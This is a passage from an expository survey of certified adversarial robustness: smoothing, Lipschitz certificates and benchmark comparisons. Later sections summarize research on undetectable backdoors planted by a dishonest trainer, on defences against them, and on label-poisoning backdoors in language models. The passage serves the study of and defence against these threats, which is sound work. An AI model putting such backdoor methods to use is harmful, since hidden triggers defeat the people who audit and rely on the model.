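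Nobody can compute p exactly, so testers estimate it by sampling and put a lower confidence bound in the formula. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical test on CIFAR-10 that uses 100 noisy copies of an image to choose the top class and 10,000 to estimate its probability at 99.9% confidence. If the lower bound is below one half, the classifier abstains. To get a lower bound of 0.9, the classifier must assign about 9,090 of the 10,000 copies to the top class.

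Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies, all agreeing, would raise the radius to 1.91. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

The certificate has two other limits. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test of 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, so the base classifier may still have adversarial examples very close to the same image. Anyone who uses the base classifier alone to save computation loses the guarantee.

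#### The best figures under l2

A base classifier has to work on noisy images. One solution is to remove the noise first with a diffusion model, much as the purification defences did. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that errors in this step make the images less like those the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the noise it handled worst.

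Another kind of proof limits how much the network can magnify any change to its input. If a two-class network's score f changes by at most K times the l2 distance the input moves, its answer cannot change within an l2 distance of |f| / K. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid K, but often one larger than necessary. For example, if ten layers can each double a change, the product is 1,024, even if no single change is doubled by all ten.

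Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network from operations that never magnify a change and scaled it to two billion parameters. Its certificates involve no sampling. The results compare with smoothing as follows:

| Data and method | l2 limit | No attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smoothing with adversarial training (SmoothAdv) | 0.5 | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
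| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, smoothing by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These may not be the highest figures available. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 with one mid-sized base classifier, and larger ones might do better. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reports certified accuracy that matches or beats earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method classifies a pretrained network's features, so the guarantee depends on a limit on how much those features can change when the image does. The ImageNet smoothing results come from only 100 images, so the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

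For CIFAR-10 at an l2 limit of 0.5, the best proved accuracy in the table is 13 points below the 76.36% average that Bunzel found under AutoAttack, but again the figures come from different models. Some of the gap may exist because the proved bound is loose. The smoothing proof assumes the worst possible base classifier and lowers its guarantee to allow for sampling uncertainty.

Results in different norms also can't always be compared. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives an l2 distance of 0.43. A smoothing certificate at 0.5 therefore covers every l-infinity change of up to 2/255, and the 63.4% is close to the 65.08% that Melis and colleagues proved directly. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, which is more than 10,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5. On a standard ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, the leaderboard's l-infinity limit of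 4/255 allows an l2 distance of about 6.1, so the 64% certified at a distance of 1 cannot be compared with the leaderboard's scores.

### Models that pass every efficient test

All these methods try to narrow the gap between the two bounds. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models no efficient test can narrow it. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application to get the decision it wants. Without the key, the bank cannot tell the classifier from one trained honestly.

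Their first construction works on any classifier and uses *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company makes the classifier treat part of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. A valid signature overrides the normal decision. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

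A bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot detect this construction. A bank that reads the code might notice the signature checker, but it still could not efficiently find an application on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree, so every attack would fail.

The second construction withstands a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the network's answer. Detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems that the proof assumes are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They did not extend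 the white-box result to deep networks trained in the usual way.

Suppose an honest training method always produced perfectly robust networks, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the backdoored version would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust version. This limits proofs as well as attacks. A sound verifier can never certify the backdoored network. If it were efficient and certified the honest networks, it would be a test that distinguishes them from the backdoored ones, so any efficient, sound verifier must fail to certify the honest networks too.

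A backdoor of this kind needs a dishonest trainer who plants it and keeps the key, so the result does not suggest that ordinary networks have one. By contrast, anyone can look for the adversarial examples that arise in normal training, and attackers usually find them easily. On the provable networks in Melis and colleagues' table, AutoAttack missed few errors or none. The theorem matters most to someone who receives a model from a trainer they do not trust.

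#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could demand proof that the company followed the agreed training program, but it would also have to control the random numbers used in training. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. They suggested smoothing as a partial remedy. Smoothing averages the model's outputs over nearby inputs, made by adding random noise, so small changes to an input cannot affect the result much. The dishonest company can still design a backdoor that uses changes larger than the noise.

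Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, writing that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. A dishonest trainer can make a model give the wrong answer on a chosen input and everything near it, with no noticeable loss of average accuracy, so the majority vote there is stable but wrong. The two papers are compatible because smoothing can guarantee that small changes to an input do not alter the answer, but not that the answer is correct.

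The 2024 paper instead removes backdoors by running the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three computations is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs were bad.

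This works because addition has a known structure that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives proofs for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or some other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. The proofs require no assumptions about the suspect model, but nobody has shown that recognising photographs has the structure they need.

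Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrowed the threat in another way, by considering attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training data. The model then has to learn the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

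Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and with a cryptographically hard one both stayed at chance. The defender still needs examples of triggering inputs, which may be difficult to get. The result also does not apply to the 2022 constructions, because they tamper with the random numbers or the network itself.

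### Changes and harms outside the proof

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model, so it gives no guarantee for a rotation or a sticker that takes the image outside the certified distance. Designers can certify against a broader set of changes, but they must first describe that set mathematically, and the proof's practical value depends on how well the description matches what a real attacker can do.

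Robustness is harder to prove for language models. Two prompts can make the same request in completely different words, so a limit on the number of changed characters would exclude most of the attacks that matter. A harmful answer also has no formal definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compared six automated judges of jailbreaks on 100 prompts and responses, using the majority vote of three expert annotators as the standard of correctness. A verifier cannot prove that no prompt produces a harmful answer until someone replaces that vote with a precise rule. It could, however, prove that a system never outputs a particular password, because that property has an exact definition.
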